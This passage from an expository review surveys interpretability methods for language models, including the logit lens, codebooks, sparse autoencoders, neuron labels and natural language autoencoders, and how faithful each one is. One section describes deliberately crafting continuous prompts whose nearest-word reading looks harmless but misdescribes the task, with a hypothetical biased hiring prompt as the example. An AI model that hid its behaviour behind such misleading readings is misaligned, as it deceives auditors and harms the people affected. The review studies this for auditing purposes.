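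*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and learns codes for its activations afterwards. The codes therefore describe the original model, but the model does not have to use them. Other researchers use codebooks mainly to improve prediction. The model in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) predicts the next "concept", which covers several tokens, as a weighted mixture of codes. Because the weights are graded, what the model passes on is no longer limited to log₂ K bits.

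### When a larger codebook does not help

The Gaussian formula implies that adding codes reduces the error, but Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, found that it can also make a model's representations less stable. Raju trained a small transformer on simulated physical systems, including the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. To measure distortion, Raju compared the model's representations of clean sequences with those of slightly noisy copies. After rotating and rescaling one set to fit the other as closely as possible, Raju measured the remaining mismatch, which is zero if the noise has not changed the shape of the set.

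As the codebook grew from 32 to 1,024 codes, the reconstruction error fell 700-fold, from 0.098 to 0.00014. This is close to the 1,024-fold drop that the Gaussian formula gives for a single number. But distortion was lowest with 64 codes, at 0.073. It was 0.100 with 512 codes and 0.105 with 1,024, both slightly worse than the 0.096 for 256 equal bins.

Raju explains that more codes mean more boundaries, so the same noise is more likely to push an input across one, as happened between (1.9, 1) and (2.1, 1). That can't be the whole explanation, because the jumps also get shorter as the codes get closer together. The transformer also has to learn which codes are neighbours, since their index numbers don't show this, and that is probably harder with 1,024 codes than with 64. Raju also reports that distortion is proportional to 1/log K, but 1/log K falls as the codebook grows, while these figures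 rise.

Changing the training target made a larger difference. When the transformer was trained to predict a number instead of choosing one of 256 bins, distortion fell from 0.096 to 0.034, even though its inputs were still binned. Much of the distortion in the original model therefore came from training it to choose between categories.

The codes in these experiments stand for physical values, not human words, so the results are evidence only about discretisation. Raju warns against extending them to natural language.

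Even a very small codebook can preserve some useful information. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) attached a codebook of eight codes to the video model V-JEPA 2 without changing the model. Liu compared pairs of actions that differed in the angle of a grasp, the shape of an object or the timing of a movement. In every pair, the code frequencies differed between the two actions by far too much to attribute to chance.

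But the codes conveyed only 0.036 to 0.117 bits about which action the video showed. Liu compares this with the 3 bits that eight codes could carry. A fairer maximum is 1 bit, which is enough to distinguish two equally common actions, and the codes conveyed less than an eighth of that. The same codes appeared in both actions in different proportions, so we can't safely name any single code "grasp". The actions may also differ in other ways, such as their backgrounds, and Liu leaves experiments that change one physical property at a time to later work.

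### The logit lens

A language model already contains a codebook of words. It stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary and uses these vectors to turn its last activation into a prediction. People can use the same vectors to read other activations, rounding each one to the nearest word. Unlike in vector quantisation, where the model computes with the rounded vector, the model here keeps the full vector and only the reader receives the word. The model therefore loses no accuracy, but nothing in its training forces the word to be a good description.

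The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the best-known method, the logit lens, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. A model normally computes the scores for its next token, called logits, only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same calculation at an earlier layer:

logits = W h

Here h is the activation after a standard rescaling, and W contains one row for each token. Each token's score is the dot product of h and that token's row, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The "nearest" word here is the token with the highest score. The largest GPT-2 model has 50,257 tokens, so naming the top one conveys at most 15.6 bits about an activation of 1,600 numbers.

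The readings often make sense. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gives "oreceptor" at one layer and the correct "oregressive" later. Early layers generally give diffuse predictions, which later layers narrow down, according to Barez and colleagues' survey. The method works partly because each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the numbers in the same coordinates throughout the model. A model could perform the same computation with different coordinates at each layer, and the lens would then produce nonsense.

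*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Its alternative, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer that makes the reading match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This gives more sensible words, but they are still predictions of the next token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used the tuned lens and found that the top words in early layers are mostly very common ones. When "the" appears in an early layer, it is better read as a statistical guess than as the topic of the activation.

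The lens can also miss information that the model certainly has. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2's input contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". The model correctly predicts "plasma" as the next word. The lens ranks "plasma" low until the very last layers, yet the model must have kept some record of the word to copy it.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this kind of gap on 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms or past tenses, in six models. For each task, Nadaf averaged a model's activations on prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for prompts without them. Adding the resulting vector to the activations steers the model towards the task. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering produced the right answer more than 10% of the time, but at every layer the answer was among the logit lens's top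 ten words no more than 10% of the time. The reverse happened in only three combinations.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Nadaf ran the lens on the model before steering, when it may not have been working on the task. Two other results are more convincing. The lens produced incoherent lists of words for some vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. When Nadaf read the activations after steering, the readings for the ten hidden cases hardly changed in the Llama and Gemma models, although the steering had worked. A small neural network trained to find the answers succeeded in five of the ten cases, so some of the information was present in a form the lens could not decode.

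A word that the lens displays may have no effect on the model's answer. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers can overwrite an earlier layer's top word. As with a probe, only altering the activation can show whether the model uses what the lens displays.

### Prompts that read as something else

Rounding to words can also mislead when the vectors are part of the input. A continuous prompt is a short list of vectors placed before a model's ordinary input. Engineers train these vectors, but not the model, until the model does a task well. To interpret the prompt, people can replace each vector with its nearest token and read the result as text.

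Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked whether that text has to describe the task. They trained prompts for GPT-2 to classify text, but added a second goal, which was to stay close to a sentence they had chosen. The training minimised

error on the task + γ × distance from the chosen sentence

where γ sets the importance of the second goal. They used 62 sentences, consisting of instructions for other tasks and random passages from a large collection of text. The table compares the accuracy of these prompts with that of prompts trained without the second goal. The last column measures how closely the rounded text matched the chosen sentence, where 100 is a perfect match.

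| Task | Accuracy without a chosen sentence | Accuracy with one | Match with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Type of answer wanted | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, but when rounded to the nearest words, it read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews but read as a line of computer code. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average whether or not the chosen sentence correctly described the task.

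Many prompts share one reading because infinitely many vectors round to each token. Khashabi and colleagues choose the token with the highest dot product, and doubling a vector doubles all its dot products, so the same token is chosen even though the model receives a different input. A deep network can also respond very differently to vectors that are close together. On film reviews with two ratings, the accuracy lost by disguising prompts shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest, which suggests that disguised prompts are easier to find in larger models. Prompts of only four tokens were much harder to disguise.

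Khashabi and colleagues searched for these prompts deliberately, so their results show that someone could produce a fluent but false reading on purpose, not how often ordinary training produces one. They imagine a company that sells a prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers the harmless words nearest to it, while the prompt puts a minority group at a disadvantage. A customer could test the reading by giving the model those words as an ordinary prompt. If the rankings changed, the words would not adequately describe the original prompt. If the rankings stayed the same on a few test applications, the customer would still not know how the prompt treats groups that the test left out.

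## Describing activations with a learned dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a sum of stored directions, each with its own strength, whereas a codebook replaces each activation, or each segment of one, with a stored vector of fixed strength. Researchers call these directions features and the whole list a dictionary. A description might read "2.1 × French + 0.8 × legal language + 0.3 × negation", although the names are added only after training. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions, but only a few entries are active for any one token, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse".

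### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted stage. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed at OpenAI, the restriction is a limit on the number of active features:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation and b is a learned offset. The encoder, W_enc, computes one weighted sum of the activation's numbers for each feature. The sparsity rule, TopK, keeps the k largest sums as feature strengths and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, W_dec, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to minimise the loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared error of the reconstruction.

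Suppose a dictionary has just two features, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with k = 1 and no offset. The activation (3, 1) from the codebook example gives the sums 3 and 1. The rule keeps only the 3, so the reconstruction is (3, 0), with a squared error of 1. The activation (5, −1) becomes (5, 0). The codebook rounded both activations to (4, 0), so graded strengths preserve a difference that the codebook lost, but both reconstructions still lose the second number.

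Other designs use different sparsity rules. The oldest sets negative sums to zero and adds a penalty on the total strength. Gao and colleagues note that this penalty pushes every strength towards zero. Google DeepMind's dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models use a rule called JumpReLU (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). Each feature has a learned threshold, and any sum that isn't above it becomes zero, while the rest stay unchanged. The loss includes a penalty for each active feature, so activating a feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty.

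Training does not name the directions it produces. A language model, or less often a person, reads passages in which a feature fires (has a strength above zero) and writes a short label for it. Information can be lost when the dictionary fails to reconstruct part of an activation, and also when a label fails to describe part of what its feature responds to. A longer dictionary can reduce the first loss, but it does not fix a bad label. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely long dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, and still reveal nothing about the activations' structure.

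The usual score for reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. FVE is 0 if the reconstruction is always the average activation and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect.

### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

FVE gives errors of the same size equal weight, but some may affect the model's output more than others. Researchers therefore replace the real activation with the reconstruction, let the later layers run as usual, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

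An older way to report the result compares it with replacing the activation with zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose a model's normal loss is 2, replacing its activations with zeros raises the loss to 12, and replacing them with the dictionary's reconstruction raises it to 2.18. The reconstruction avoids 9.82 of the 10-point increase, so it scores 98.2%. Gao and colleagues got this score in 2024 with a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

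Both figures describe the same substitution. The first looks good because replacing the activations with zeros ruins the model, so almost any other replacement does better. The second looks bad because loss falls more slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss can cancel the gain from most of the training compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. In the replies, Gao agreed that equivalent compute was the better measure, while Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, cautioned that the conversion is hard to do accurately.

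*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports increases in loss of 0.080 to 0.238 nats per prediction across nine smaller models with public weights (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An increase of 0.080 nats lowers the typical probability given to the correct next token by about 8%, and one of 0.238 lowers it by about 21%. The last column of the table shows the increase when the direction in which the activations vary most bypasses the dictionary.

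| Model | Normal loss | Increase with reconstruction | Increase with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Comparing the two Pythia models gives a rough measure of the damage in terms of compute, because their developers trained them on the same amount of text. With the reconstruction, the larger model's loss is 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of the smaller one, which took about a fifth of the compute to train. The larger Gemma model is damaged much less, and its loss rises to 2.965, still well below that of the smaller Gemma. In Qwen, a single direction accounts for nearly half the damage, so part of the damage comes from a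 technical fault that developers can fix.

These figures are for one layer at a time. *ReSAE* (2026) replaced four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once, using dictionaries that describe a residual of each layer's activation instead of all of it. In the best case, where each dictionary received the original model's activation, the loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398. When the dictionaries run in sequence, the later ones receive activations that the earlier ones have altered, and the predictions get worse. The residual dictionaries explained less of the variance than ordinary ones at every level of sparsity but preserved the model's predictions better, so a higher FVE does not guarantee a more faithful description.

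### Structure in the leftover error

In the two-feature example, the errors for (3, 1) and (5, −1) are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each error is the activation with its first number set to 0, so a linear formula predicts the error perfectly. This happens because the dictionary lacks a usable feature for the direction of the second number.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried the same kind of prediction on hundreds of dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Depending on the dictionary, a linear formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors. It predicted the size of the errors better, usually 70% to 95% of the variance. Small and large dictionaries reconstructed mostly the same tokens badly.

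In the middle layers, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. The nonlinear part, which the linear formula cannot predict, stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance when the number of active features was also constant. If that trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will not remove the nonlinear error. In other layers, the nonlinear part shrank somewhat. Gao and colleagues had separately found that a curve that levels off above zero best described their reconstruction errors.

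Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each part of the error. The dictionary for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its labels predicted its features about five percentage points less well. A more thorough search for the best features and strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. These results suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer of the features that a longer dictionary would eventually learn. Restoring the nonlinear part still improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so it is not just harmless noise.

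Gurnee found that reconstruction errors hurt predictions more than random changes to activations of the same size, which suggested that dictionaries miss something especially important. Engels and colleagues recount that later work found no such difference when the random changes followed the direction from one real activation to another. Gurnee had used changes in arbitrary directions, to which models are less sensitive.

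### Error terms in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing uses dictionaries to work out how features in one layer produce features in the next. It relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a feedforward block from its input. Substituting transcoders for these blocks gives a replacement model that people can follow from feature to feature.

No transcoder predicts its block perfectly, so the errors would soon change the answer. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by adding an error term for each prompt:

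real output = output of the features + error term

The replacement model then gives exactly the same answer as the original on that prompt by construction, however good or bad the features are. The error term has no label, and the tracing cannot show what produced it. If much of the influence on an answer comes from error terms, the readable path explains only part of the computation. Engels and colleagues found that dictionaries for earlier components could explain at most about 10% of the total error in a later one.

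McDougall and colleagues reduce the error by adding a direct linear route from the transcoder's input to its output, so the features can describe the nonlinear part of the computation. But no named feature describes the information that takes the direct route, which makes it like the side channel in a concept bottleneck model.

### Splitting one feature into several

A concept that has one feature in a short dictionary may have several narrower ones in a longer dictionary. Researchers call this feature splitting. Anthropic researchers found an early case in 2023 in a small language model. In a short dictionary, one feature fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A longer dictionary for the same model had three base64 features, one that fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on strings that decode into ordinary text.

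The number of "base64 features" depends on the dictionary length the researchers chose, though neither dictionary is wrong. Someone who monitors only the "letters" feature would miss many base64 strings that the older feature detected.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues examined this dependence in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). A canonical set of features would be complete, and none of them could be broken down further. The researchers inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, which showed that it was incomplete. Others were more specific versions of features it already had. They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary and found that it split seemingly basic features into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, was split into parts such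 as "scientist" and "Germany".

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. This is sensible if an auditor is looking for leads, but less helpful if the auditor wants to show that a model has no feature for some dangerous topic, because a larger dictionary may contain one.

### The "starts with S" feature that misses "short"

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains in the dictionary but stops firing on some of its examples. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They found a feature that fired on words starting with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" carried the information that it starts with S.

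The sparsity rule itself can cause this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the particular meaning of "short", at right angles and each of length 1. Ignoring everything else, suppose that the model represents "sun" as s and "short" as s + w. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both words perfectly:

| Dictionary | Active features for "sun" | Active features for "short" |
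|---|---|---|
| s and w | s | s and w |
| s and s + w | s | s + w |

The second needs only one active feature for "short", so a penalty on active features favours it. The encoder can turn off the general feature for "short" by computing s − w, which is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short".

The feature now means "starts with S, unless the word has a feature of its own" rather than "starts with S". Every passage in which it fires still fits the original label, so someone who checks only those passages will find nothing wrong. They will find the fault only if they list words starting with S and check whether the feature fails to fire on any of them.

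McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. This favours general features early in the dictionary. Other researchers have found that the method reduces absorption, but McDougall and colleagues say it is an open question whether it also helps with splitting.

### Circles cut into pieces

A sparse autoencoder assumes that each feature is a single direction, but Engels and others found that Mistral and Llama models arrange some concepts, such as the days of the week, in a circle.

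Suppose that a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, with all times equally common. A dictionary has n features spaced evenly around the circle, and only one may be active. If the point is at an angle δ from the nearest feature, the smallest possible squared error is sin²δ. Averaged over the circle, this comes to

1/2 − (n / 4π) sin(2π / n)

| Features on the circle | Variance left unexplained |
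|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% |
| 12 | 2.3% |
| 24 | 0.6% |

Each longer dictionary reduces the error further, so the circle keeps splitting into narrower pieces, although the model has only one two-dimensional variable. The labels "1 a.m." and "2 a.m." would look like separate concepts. If two features can be active at once, four directions, at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., are enough to remove the error. But the dictionary then describes 3 a.m. as 0.71 × midnight + 0.71 × 6 a.m., which a reader could take to mean that the text mentions both times.

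Researchers can sometimes recover the circle by comparing the features' directions, which are not shown in the list of labels. The July 2024 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that most interpretability methods could adapt to features with several dimensions, as long as those features still combine linearly. If the features did not combine linearly, the researchers would have to start again.

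Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues generalise the problem in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025). Each sparsity rule works well only if the concepts have a certain geometry. A JumpReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary. If mild annoyance and fury lie in the same direction at different distances, one feature can pick out fury, or both together, but not annoyance alone. TopK distinguishes concepts mainly by their direction and gives every activation the same number of features. With k = 5, an activation gets five features whether it needs two or eight. In their experiments, dictionaries failed to recover concepts that did not fit the rule's geometry, so a feature may be missing because of the dictionary's design.

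### Dictionaries with random parts

If good scores depended on finding the model's own concepts, random features should score badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by setting either the encoder or the decoder to random values and training only the rest. With a random decoder, the features' directions are arbitrary, but the encoder still learns when to use them.

These random dictionaries did modestly worse than fully trained ones when their reconstructions replaced the real activations. They scored 3 to 8% lower when researchers used five features at a time to detect known properties of a text. A version whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points matched and sometimes beat ordinary trained dictionaries.

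The result resembles that of the concept models that classified images well using random words. It means that these scores are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the units the model uses. It does not prove that trained features are meaningless, because half of each random dictionary still learned from the data.

### How often a label predicts its feature

McDougall and colleagues check labels in two steps. They first give a language model passages in which a feature fires and passages in which it does not, and the model writes an explanation. They then give a model the explanation and a shuffled list of passages, and it has to pick out those in which the feature fires. Features that fire rarely tended to get somewhat better scores.

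Such a test can fail to detect that a label is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored high in an earlier automatic test because it covered every passage in which the feature fired, but it would also wrongly predict firing at "bus stop". The label had good recall (the share of actual firings that it predicts) but poor precision (the share of its predictions that are correct).

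Gao and colleagues measured precision and recall using explanations made of short word patterns instead of English sentences. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it was nearly always right when it predicted that the feature would fire, but it missed almost half the cases where the feature did fire. Another feature's pattern had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Word patterns are crude explanations, and English labels might have done better, but Gao and colleagues found their precision impractical to measure.

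Poor precision is easy to overlook when the feature fires in half of the test passages. Suppose a label correctly predicts whether its feature fires for 95% of the passages in each half, but the feature fires in only one of every 1,000 ordinary passages. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the label would correctly predict firing in 95 of the 100 where the feature fires, and wrongly predict it in 4,995 of the other 99,900. Fewer than 2% of its predictions of firing would be correct.

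### Reading neurons instead

Neurons avoid several of these problems because they are already part of the model. Researchers don't have to choose how many there are, and keeping all of them leaves no reconstruction error. Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because neurons seemed unreadable. In one OpenAI project from 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

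Each neuron has two "poles", its positive outputs and its negative outputs. Cammarata now estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He attributes the difference from 2023 to better tools and newer models. He also argues that many apparently unrelated jobs grew out of one another. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

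That neuron has an understandable history, but the label "iy" would still be misleading. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak outputs are included and what counts as a single job. The estimate is therefore better evidence that neurons are not arbitrary mixtures than that a few words can describe each one.

Other researchers, using different methods, have also undermined the assumption that sparsity requires a dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in feedforward blocks gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace circuits. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron outputs in the parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B they tested, the loss rose by 2.9%. By comparison, replacing a single activation with a dictionary's reconstruction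 raised the loss by 2.0% to 8.0% in the nine models above. These two experiments used different models and altered different components, so they do not show which method is better.

The neuron count is less encouraging. inneratom-ai points out that the 7.8% amounts to 320 neurons per layer for each token, not counting a group of neurons that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. The comparison of Gemma 3 models showed that the count also grows with model size.

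Neurons also need labels, so the second kind of loss remains. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire with 95% accuracy, but they were tested against random text, where a broad description can do well. A stricter test removed a neuron and replaced its strong outputs with values that a language model had guessed from the description alone. The guessed values repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong outputs could repair. The remaining 27% roughly indicates how much a good description still leaves out, even for strong outputs, which were the easiest to describe.

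Shone and Dunlap address the further objections that the meaning of a neuron's output might change between layers and that models spread facts over many neurons. They found that the meaning stays roughly the same across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong does usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts. A reader can therefore understand the individual neurons, but still has to combine their meanings to find the fact.

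Their finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once also depends on a vocabulary. They read each neuron's output with a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The tool identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, so it may miss anything else a neuron adds.

The case for neurons is strongest inside feedforward blocks, where a researcher can now reasonably start with neurons and train a dictionary only if they prove inadequate. The case is weaker for the activation passed between layers, which has no neurons of its own and also contains the output of attention heads. Alternatives to a dictionary there include probes for particular properties. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity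 search to choose neurons for safety work. These neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering models, but usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved from trying to fully decompose models towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A partial dictionary, or a few well-understood neurons, may be enough for some of that work. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Labels for neurons or learned features may be least reliable in those situations if researchers have tested them only on ordinary text.

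## Writing out an activation as English text

Reading an activation through labels for neurons or learned features means combining dozens or even hundreds of short labels written in advance. A natural language autoencoder instead writes a new description of each activation in a few paragraphs of English. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns by reconstructing activations, but it has to reconstruct them from the English description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and published it in May 2026, with trained versions for several open models.

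### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. The target is the model that people want to understand, and it does not change during training. The verbaliser learns to turn the target's activations into text, and the reconstructor learns to turn the text back into activations.

1. The target processes a passage. The researchers take its activation h for one token, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and rescale it to length 1.
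2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, h takes the place of the vector for a word. The verbaliser then writes a description z of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It processes z inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear formula turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction ĥ.

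Training minimises the loss

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

and the score is the same fraction of variance explained as for feature dictionaries:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Because of the rescaling, neither formula measures whether the text conveys how large the activation was.

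The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on pairs of descriptions and activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because it chooses separate words and the reconstruction error does not vary smoothly with those choices. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely.

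The loss doesn't require readable English, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore added a warm start, which first trains both models on ordinary summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. It never saw the activations, so these summaries are guesses based on the text. The verbaliser learned to write the summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict activations from the summaries. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this initial style.

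The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the reinforcement stage raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 for Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Reading also takes a lot of compute, because each activation requires about 500 tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

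### What the unexplained share can tell us

An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, so the description, as this reconstructor uses it, is not a complete substitute for the activation. The verbaliser may have left something out, English may have no convenient way to express it, or the text may contain it in a form that the reconstructor failed to use. The 30% is therefore not a measure of how much the text missed of what the model was representing. As with feature dictionaries, FVE also doesn't measure whether the missing part affects the model's behaviour.

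The explained share (FVE) compares two lists of numbers, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the description is true. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions revealed known facts, such as a user's occupation. This comparison is loose because the target models differ.

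Within a single training run, the descriptions became more informative as FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly. On one of the five tests, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

### Themes, details and invented facts

A confabulation is a fluent claim that appears in a description but has no support in the source. When Opus 4.6 processed a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. In another example from Anthropic, involving the couplet about the carrot, the description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that was nowhere in the input.

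To find out which kinds of claims are more reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the input. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specific details. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives the rates as 64% for themes, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

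Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for themes and repeated points in the descriptions, and try to confirm anything important by another method. This is sensible, but repetition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbaliser may make the same mistake about each of them.

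The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The quality of the writing declined steadily. The checks for false claims cover only claims about the input. A reader can check the transcript for a white jacket, but can't check in the same way whether the model was planning a rhyme.

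Zhang and Turner tested how much reconstruction depends on the descriptions being true. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the summaries used for the warm start. In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to include the sentence, but reinforcement removed it within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without improving the reconstruction.

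False statements about the passage lasted much longer. In another version, Claude wrote summaries meant to be entirely false. After the warm start, this autoencoder had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the normal autoencoder. By the end of training, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70, although a judge model rated 99.3% of its claims about the passage as false.

Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and much of the reconstruction depends on that word. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each normal summary, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the passage in ways that the reconstructor could learn.

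### Does better reconstruction bring more confabulation?

In the normal version, reinforcement reduced the share of claims that the judge rated as true from 21% to 7.6%. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, also found that descriptions became less truthful when they retrained autoencoders for three open models. The correlation between FVE and their confabulation index was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma.

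These correlations conflict with Anthropic's flat rate less than they seem to. The index averages the share of claims that the source contradicts or fails to support with the number of writing defects, and Anthropic also found that the writing got worse. FVE rises throughout training, so anything else that rises steadily will correlate with it. But confabulation considered separately also increased, by as much as 11 percentage points. Since two groups using different judges found an increase, it is probably real for small open models. Anthropic measured much larger models with its own judge and training data, and nobody has yet shown which of these differences accounts for the flat rate.

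Lek and colleagues also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. A judge model split each description into claims and compared them with the source, leaving out predictions of future text and claims about hidden computation. In a second test, another judge was given only the description and had to pick the passage's real continuation from ten options.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text these claims take up | Right continuation picked |
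|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

A description can be mostly false and still very informative, because a wrong detail may be close to the right one. One source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The retrained Qwen autoencoder's description gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader can infer from them that the passage is about someone's real name, and two of the surnames resemble Grizzell. Training rewards such clues because the reconstructor can use them, but a person who copied "Tracy Ellzell" into an incident report would be recording a false name.

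### The average hides the alternatives

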